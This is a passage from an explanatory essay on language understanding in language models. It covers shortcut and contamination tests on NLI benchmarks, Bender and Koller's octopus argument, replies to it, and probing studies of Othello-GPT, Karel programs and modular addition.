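In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on both datasets in November 2026. They removed all the nouns or other kinds of words, or shuffled the word order, and measured how much of each model's performance remained. Without its nouns, the contradiction about the bamboo seller reads "A is not taking for any of her". People can hardly judge such a sentence, but it still contains the "not".

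Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

*R* = 100 × (*s*<sub>pert</sub> − *c*) / (*s*<sub>clean</sub> − *c*)

Here *s*<sub>clean</sub> is the score on intact pairs, *s*<sub>pert</sub> is the score on altered pairs, and *c* is the score from guessing, which is 33.3% with three possible answers. *R* is 100 if the change doesn't lower the score and 0 if the score drops to chance. For example, a model with 89.3% accuracy on intact pairs and an *R* of 70 when nouns are removed would score 33.3 + 0.70 × (89.3 − 33.3), or about 72.5%, on the altered pairs.

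Many models also favour one answer when the sentences are damaged. With nouns removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Where the researchers had a model's score for each possible answer, they corrected for this bias by subtracting each answer's average score across all pairs. The correction raised DeepSeek's *R* from 22 to 49. For OLMo 3 32B, an open model, corrected accuracy fell from 90.8% to 73.3%, which gives an *R* of 70.

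| Model | MNLI, intact accuracy | MNLI, *R* without nouns | ANLI, intact accuracy | ANLI, *R* without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained for the task) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
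| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, had nearly the same *R* on MNLI. When the words were shuffled, the four open models kept 32–52% on MNLI and 2–18% on ANLI.

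### Contamination or shortcuts?

One possible explanation is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. MNLI is old and widely available, so a model might recognise a pair from its training data even without the nouns. The other is that cues like "not" remain after the nouns are deleted.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from the tests. They found matches for 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI. If familiarity with the premises made models more robust, the model should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared in the training data.

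They also compared pairs whose premises appeared in the data with pairs whose premises did not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a difference larger than chance would normally produce, and these differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four such results. However, the search would miss paraphrased copies, and the training data for most of the other models is secret.

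To test the shortcut explanation, the researchers trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and called the pairs it got right "easy". OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on the others when the researchers deleted the nouns, but it lost more on easy pairs when they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never". The smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8 showed the same reversal, but the other five models did not fully show it on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs than on the others when the nouns were deleted.

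### The 368 new pairs

The best evidence comes from 368 pairs that none of the models could have seen, because the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote 168 hypotheses in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid MNLI's best-known cues. The remaining 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels matched those answers.

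If the models' robustness came from remembering MNLI's pairs, it should have disappeared on all the new ones. Instead, it depended on the style:

| What remains of the new pairs | *R*, MNLI style | *R*, without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns (eight models) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing, and every model tested kept less of it on them when the small words were missing. Memorizing particular pairs cannot explain this, but the models may have learned the cues from MNLI's training pairs, which would be a less direct effect of contamination.

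The new pairs exaggerate the cues somewhat. The classifier given only the hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most pairs received a label from only one volunteer. But difficulty or length alone can't easily explain the reversal, because the same pairs were more robust under one deletion and less robust under the other.

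### The reasoning model

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, had similar shares on the two datasets, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Its MNLI share was within the range of the other models, so it differed from them mostly on ANLI. Reasoning may help a model work out what the missing words were, but the study did not test this.

This is weak evidence that reasoning removes the shortcut. It comes from one model on 400 pairs per task, and sampling error alone could move the MNLI figure by about 13 points in either direction. The researchers also could not correct Grok's scores for a preference for one answer, a correction that had changed DeepSeek's *R* by 27 points. On the new pairs, Grok followed the usual pattern, keeping 50% on the MNLI-style ones and 42% on the others.

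### Sentence patterns

Grammar can also act as a cue. If training questions about countries often have the same grammatical form, a model might recognise the form and ignore the meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

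In their main experiment, they trained OLMo-2 models further on simple facts, such as which country a place is in, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. It still got 93% right when they replaced key words in the usual pattern with their opposites. It got only 13% right when they filled the same pattern with random words, so the Paris example is not typical.

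The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut when researchers build it into the data, but not how often ordinary training teaches it. Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models. GPT-4o scored 69% at judging the mood of a text when they reworded the instructions using familiar patterns, and 36% when they used unfamiliar ones. They did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. This sorting partly explains the lower scores on the other patterns. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative, and they did not test reasoning models. A later section covers how such models handle altered mathematics problems.

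Small models fine-tuned for a single job have related weaknesses. Chen and Besenk found in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) that classifiers for film reviews, news and software issues relied too much on names and formatting.

### What a surviving score can mean

A model can also answer a comprehension question without the passage by using information it learned in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. Without the passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using answers learned in training rather than simple cues in the wording.

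Language models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without seeing it, either by using a shortcut or by inferring the question from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a school science test right. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling.

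Balepur and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning to see which method they used. On the science test, when a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, but only 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. This suggests that many of the right answers came from inferring the question, although a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

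A good score without nouns therefore shows that the benchmark's remaining words are often enough to predict the label, but not how the model would use a complete sentence. On the new pairs without the usual cues, all eight models got 93–98% right when the sentences were intact, so they could draw the inferences without those cues. HANS and the rewritten premises provide more direct evidence of shortcuts, because each altered pair still has a definite right answer and a model that follows the cue gets it wrong.

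Benchmark designers can look for such cues before they release a dataset. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a Hebrew NLI test. Two classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored 41% and 42% on it, compared with 47% and 58% on an older Hebrew dataset.

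## What do the octopus and stochastic-parrot arguments claim?

Niven and Kao showed that BERT used cues such as "not" to choose its answers, but their result covers one model and one dataset. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made a more general argument that does not depend on any test. They argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it sees.

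### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller call any observable realisation of language "form". This includes marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* is the set of expressions, and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers want to convey or bring about. *M* is the subset of *E* × *I* containing the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use *e* to convey *i*. One such pair is "Open the window!" and the wish that the listener open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Intents can concern physical things or abstract ones, such as a bank account or an imaginary world.

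Words also have a standing meaning, which stays the same across their uses. A listener starts from that meaning and works out what the speaker intends from the situation and guesses about the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. The training data for such a system contains many expressions but none of the intents or standing meanings that go with them.

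### The octopus on the cable

A thought experiment illustrates the problem. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. It has never seen anything on land, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

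O may succeed at small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect O to fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real objects.

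This differs from Searle's Chinese room, where the answers are perfect. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's answers would eventually go wrong.

### Java code and children

A second thought experiment doesn't require the model to be creative. Developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but give it no compiler and no examples of program output. They ask it to run a program. Bender and Koller treat a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A program that doubles a number might contain the text "return 2 * x", but nothing in that text shows that an input of 3 produces 6.

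In a parallel case, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with no link between the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are ridiculously unfair, but argue that they are unfair because of what the training data lacks.

They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings show that children need interaction, but they are weak evidence about a learner that works differently and sees far more text than any child hears.

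### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out that relation.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

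The first two steps are definitions, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Intents never appear in the text, but a learner can often infer things that never appear in its data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It was trained without zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

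Some things cannot be inferred from text, however. If a left-right mirror image of A and B's islands existed, and its inhabitants wrote exactly the same messages, O could not tell from the messages which of the two worlds it was listening to, so it could never learn which side "left" refers to. This supports step 3. But O could still learn from the messages that someone who faces north and turns right twice ends up facing south, and its directions to A would be correct in either world.

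The example therefore does not support step 5. If two interpretations fit everything that A and B could ever write, no exchange of messages can reveal that O has failed to choose between them. To predict failure in conversation, Bender and Koller need the stronger claim that text also leaves out information that affects which reply is right.

They come closest to defending that claim when they discuss whether a huge amount of text would be enough. They write that people keep forming new intents, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a finite rule can produce infinitely many right answers, as the rule for addition does. Whether a system can learn such rules from text alone depends on the subject matter, and a definition of meaning cannot settle the question.

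### Is the conclusion in the definition?

Julian Michael (2020) writes in *To Dissect an Octopus* that the paper's argument may seem to some AI researchers like a quibble about definitions. Bender had called it a category error to say that a system trained only on form understands meaning. If understanding meaning requires contact with something outside language, step 4 follows without any evidence, and nothing a model writes could be evidence against it.

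Bender and Koller reply that they made their definition as general as they could, and that one without a link to the world would ignore what people use language for. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but their conclusion still applies only to "meaning" in that sense.

Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how their argument can accommodate contrary evidence. Some systems learn to translate after training on two languages separately, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller accept that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, a reply they could give about any task a model masters.

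That reply is sometimes correct. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which a system has to decide what a pronoun refers to. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Researchers later found shortcuts in it. But Michael notes that someone who always gives this reply can never learn anything from a test.

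Step 5, at least, is a cautious prediction that some test will expose the model, but it doesn't specify which test or when. Bender and Koller tried two examples on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. In one, they gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other went off topic. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

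That was wrong. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts the same year on GPT-3, a larger model that had also learned only from text. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some careful prompting, gave reasonable advice about the bear. The bear advice is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because GPT-3 could have been repeating what park services tell hikers, whereas Bender and Koller had meant the example to illustrate how people handle new situations. Bender said in the discussion that the octopus was meant to show what a model's input lacks, and that whether it could fool A was not really the point.

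GPT-2's failures were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The model had learned to continue web pages, including stories in which a character may well get a sum wrong. Michael gives a similar example from BERT, whose first choice to complete "A robin is not a ___" was "robin". Predicting likely text doesn't always mean producing true statements, so a false statement doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

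### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the object it picks out. "Justice" has no obvious object and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both have meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing that. Something is a postage stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery, so a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online.

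On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Text contains a lot of information about those relations because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill cite research that matched words across two languages without a dictionary, by comparing their positions in each language's network of relations. In another study, a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, meaning which colours resemble which.

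They conclude that the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as its appearance. They compare the octopus to people who know a lot about water but not that it is H<sub>2</sub>O. Those people have an incomplete concept of water, but nobody would say the word is meaningless to them.

Some of these examples, such as "justice", are not counterexamples, because Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent and explicitly allow intents about abstract and imaginary things. They also reject the general approach in advance, writing that a network of relations between expressions could be learned from form but would still not connect language to anything else. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory based on inferences between sentences needs some interaction with the world to ground words, which means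 connecting them to things outside text.

Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words, but treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. The two sides therefore agree on most of what the octopus can and cannot do. They differ on whether a concept with no link to the world is a partial concept or not a concept at all. Piantadosi and Hill cite a result that favours calling it a partial concept. After only a few examples linking words to the world, large language models could align the rest of their internal structure with the world, which suggests that most of the relations were already in place. Similarly, in the mirrored islands, someone would only need to show O once which side is left.

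### What can a learner infer from assertions?

Programmers often write checks into their code. In "x = 3; assert x == 3", the second statement stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Since programmers usually expect their checks to pass, a program's text contains clues about what its expressions evaluate to. Bender and Koller accept that these clues could provide partial grounding, but say a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the checks.

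Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could get from them. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions, *e* and *e*′, have the same value in a context *κ*, meaning the text around them:

ℵ(*e*, *e*′ | *κ*) = 1 if ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | *κ*⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ is the value of *e* in that context. The learner sees only the 1 or 0, not the value. It has to use these answers to build a representation of each expression that lets another program tell which expressions are equal in any given context.

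Merrill and colleagues proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple sums. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals that expression. The first match for both 2+6 and 5+3 is 8, so the learner gives them the same representation. It can therefore group all expressions correctly by value without ever being shown a value.

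Their other theorem concerns expressions whose value depends on context, such as variables in code or pronouns in English. They constructed a family of languages that differ only in a secret number *m*, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number *n* is less than *m*. Suppose the learner asks about every *n* up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. Then *m* could be either 1,001 or infinite, since those two languages first differ at *n* = 1,001. The same problem arises after any finite number of questions, so no learner can succeed for the whole family.

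The researchers say this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, though they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. The theorem requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If *n* could not exceed a million, the learner could learn all it needed about *m* in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The difficulty is also not specific to text, because someone who could run the programs but not look up *m* would also be unable to tell, after 1,000 runs, whether *m* was 1,001 or infinite. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the limits of learning from finite data than of a need for grounding.

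### Entailment from sentence frequencies

A later paper led by William Merrill, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), reached a more favourable result about entailment, the relation between sentences that the tests in the previous section measured. If speakers always avoid redundancy, they will rarely follow a sentence with another that it entails. For example, someone who has written "Two dogs are running through a field" has no reason to add "There are animals outdoors". A model that predicted perfectly how often sentences occur together would therefore contain information about which sentences entail which.

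*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried this on real models. A similar test identified entailments well above chance across many models and datasets, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. People evidently repeat themselves more than the theory assumed, perhaps because they often summarize or explain what they have just written.

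This is evidence that the probabilities learned from text carry some information about meaning relations. It also shows that the original proof established little about actual text, because its main assumption about speakers was wrong. Entailment relates sentences to one another, so Bender and Koller could accept the result and still deny that the models had learned the relation *M*.

### Reference through other speakers

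People regularly refer to things they have never encountered. Most people know of the Andromeda galaxy only through other people's words, and someone can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Many philosophers explain this by the history of a word's use. A speaker's "Peano" refers to Peano because the speaker learned the name from others, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him.

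According to van Duijn and colleagues, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. The models learned "Peano" from people who were already using it to refer to Peano. If this is right, the octopus's messages could be about coconuts even though it could not recognise one.

On this reply, a model's words can refer to things the model knows little about, so the reply does not show that the model could help with the bear. The reply also depends on what it takes to join a chain of use. Saul Kripke, whose work made this account influential, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he is right, a model must have intentions to join the chain, and critics who deny that it has them will say that it only repeats the name, as a tape recorder does.

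Piantadosi and Hill offer two answers to that question, depending on what "intent" means. If it means that a speaker's words come from an internal representation of their meaning, they think models have such representations. If it means planning to achieve something by speaking, they think large models probably do some implicit planning, though researchers would have to look inside a model to check.

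### Images, running code and ratings

Step 2 is no longer true of most systems in use, because developers also train them on pictures, the results of running code or human ratings. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the critics' phrase describes models that differ from today's.

Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a learner with data beyond text, such as a multimodal model, could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent communicative intent, and they called research on adding pictures and interaction exciting. They also said that their argument does not apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension datasets, because the labels there specify relations of meaning. So their argument, as they stated it, does not rule out understanding in most current models.

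These sources differ in how much grounding they supply. Pictures help only if something connects them to the words, which is why the pictures and text are unconnected in the thought experiment about jumping dogs. Captioned pictures can link "coconut" to how a coconut looks, but they don't show how much it weighs or what a catapult is for. Running code comes closest to supplying what the Java example left out, because the model receives the program's output. That output may be all a learner needs to learn what programs mean, as Bender and Koller define meaning.

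Ratings give a model information about what people wanted from a reply, but a rater who cannot check a reply may prefer one that merely sounds right, much as A accepted "Cool idea, great job!"

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, doubts that live data change much, because a model that looks up whether a train has left still receives the answer as text and responds with more text. This objection may be too broad, since a person who reads a timetable also learns about the train from text. But the person has also seen trains, so the objection applies best to a model whose only information about trains comes from text.

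### The stochastic-parrots paper

Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") used the 2020 argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), as part of a broader case against building ever larger language models. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, and the dispute made the paper famous before it appeared. Bender says Google fired her co-authors, while Google said Gebru had resigned.

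Most of the paper is about harm. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It warns that text from the internet over-represents some groups and their prejudices, and that developers were collecting datasets too large to document. The authors recommend collecting only as much data as a project can afford to document.

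People understand each other by guessing what the other person believes and intends, and they do this automatically with any fluent text, including text from a machine. Bender and colleagues conclude that the coherence of such text is "in the eye of the beholder". They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen in training, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

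"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives an example of why it matters that readers supply the meaning. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and translation software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him. The Hebrew was fluent, so nothing about it suggested a mistake.

The paper argues briefly that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in these systems. To support this, it cites Bender and Koller's theoretical argument and tests, including Niven and Kao's, in which models failed once researchers removed the spurious cues.

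Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, goes through the key passage sentence by sentence and finds some of it hard to defend. The paper states that the training data never included anyone sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio replies that much of the internet is people doing just that, although the data record only their words, not their intent. The paper also says that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this claim hardest to accept, because companies now use human ratings to fit replies to an imagined reader.

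### A description or a hypothesis?

In the May 2026 post *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender (2026) recalls following the use of the phrase "stochastic parrots" on social media for about five years, at first out of linguistic interest. The phrase can be read as a description of how a language model works or as a hypothesis about what it can do.

A model can produce new text and still fit the description "stochastic parrot", because even very simple language models can recombine familiar pieces into sentences that nobody has written before. Whether the description is accurate depends on how the model works, specifically whether it stitches word sequences together haphazardly and whether anything in it corresponds to what the words are about.

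The 2021 paper also used test results as evidence. If failing a test without spurious cues is evidence that a model does not understand, then passing one should be some evidence that it does. A defender of the phrase "stochastic parrot" could answer that the tests supported the paper's statement about understanding and not the phrase, which appears in a different section. Evidence from newer models could still count against that statement.

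According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. This is false as a statement about accuracy. For example, all eight models scored far above chance on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new sentence pairs, which lacked the usual cues. Bender may have meant that nothing in a language model aims at truth, which a high score would not refute. But the comparison would then be misleading, because a Magic 8 Ball's answers have no connection to the question.

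Margaret Mitchell (2026) explains the phrase differently in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*. She writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. The phrase was meant to name that error. Mitchell is right that fluency alone does not establish intelligence, but this is a much weaker claim than the one about understanding, and it does not show that a fluent model lacks intelligence.

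A 2026 forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot" and argues that critics switch between them when one fails. One is that a language model is just a Markov chain, a system that picks each word from a table of how often it followed the previous few. The post considers this claim refuted, and notes that the paper's wording fits such systems better than it fits modern ones. Strictly speaking, any model that reads a limited amount of text at a time is a Markov chain whose state is that whole text. But a model that handles whole pages cannot get its probabilities from a table of counts, because 50,000 possible tokens form about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> sequences of just five, far more than any training data contain.

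Another of the seven claims is that a model cannot take responsibility for what it writes. The 2021 paper also makes this point, and suggests asking whether a system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of its output. This claim concerns how society treats models, so better models cannot refute it, and it is not evidence about what models can work out.

The claim that a model works "without any reference to meaning" is different, because researchers can investigate it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the dispute over grounding by examining whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill likewise hold that nobody can tell which meanings a system has by looking only at its training data or its objective. Researchers have since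 looked for such structure inside models trained on text, including some trained on programs.

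## Do models build internal models of the world?

A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that a model uses to produce its outputs. A chess program has one if it keeps a record of the board and consults it before each move, but not if it only counts which moves usually follow others, even if most of its moves are legal. Researchers test for a world model in the same two steps as for Maxi's belief, first reading the network's internal activity and then changing it.

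Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. It answers "yes" if the result is positive. A probe's success does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic's comparison with climate models. A classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if the model had no variable for them, and nobody would say that the model understood jet streams. A powerful probe might also work out the fact for itself.

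In the second step, researchers therefore alter the activations until the probe reports something else, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took both steps with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves does not show directly because a disc can change colour many times.

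The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a sequence of symbols, one for each square played, with no rules and no board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed from the random training games all those that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which account for about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%.

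Linear probes read the colours poorly. They were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27% for a network with random weights. A more flexible, non-linear probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares in the trained network but 25% in the random one, so the probe's flexibility alone does not explain its accuracy on the trained network.

Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the eight squares the network rated most likely and counted as errors any illegal squares among them and any legal squares left out. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network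 used its record of the board, because no game in its training data led to such a position.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so working out its colour means combining ownership with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. The researchers could change a disc's owner just by adding one fixed list of numbers to each layer's activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

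In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result beyond one small network by training seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that they recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and that the models had learned similar features of it.

However, Othello-GPT does not rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. They suggest that the network switches to simpler rules as the board fills up and a growing share of the empty squares become legal moves. But when they changed the internal board late in the game, the predicted moves still changed correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was using both methods. According to Beckmann and Queloz,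 later work also found narrow rules in the network, including one that favours edge squares late in the game.

### Programs for a robot

The Java example in the previous section raised the question of whether a model could learn what programs do from their text alone. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied a related case in Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid. Each training text described several starting grids and the grids that should result, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its result. They trained the model only to predict the next token, and it never saw the grids that occur partway through a program's run.

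Probes could nevertheless recover those intermediate grids from the model's activations, and became more accurate as training went on. By the end, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

The probes might have been running the programs themselves, using a copy of the text stored in the activations. To check, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions, as if "turn left" meant "turn right", and recomputed the intermediate grids. They then trained new probes to find these grids in the same activations. Probes that ran the programs themselves should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones, but the new probes did much worse. The model's activations therefore reflected the original meanings of the instructions.

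This does not refute the argument that form alone cannot yield meaning, because the training texts included the results of running the programs. Bender and Koller had excluded such results from their Java example. The experiment does show that a model can learn what happens during a program when its training texts show the grid only before and after the program runs. The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than for Othello, because the control changed the meanings of the instructions and not the model's activations.

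### Addition on a clock

Othello-GPT keeps track of a changing situation. A network can also learn a general rule. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) showed this with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. The researchers trained a one-layer network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the sums it was trained on. Beckmann and Queloz recount that its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump known as grokking.

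The network had learned to add by rotation. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows the method on smaller numbers. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes an angle of 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

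sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is the correct answer to 9 + 5 on a clock. The two angles add up to 420°, which is the same point on the circle as 60°, so the network does not have to subtract 12.

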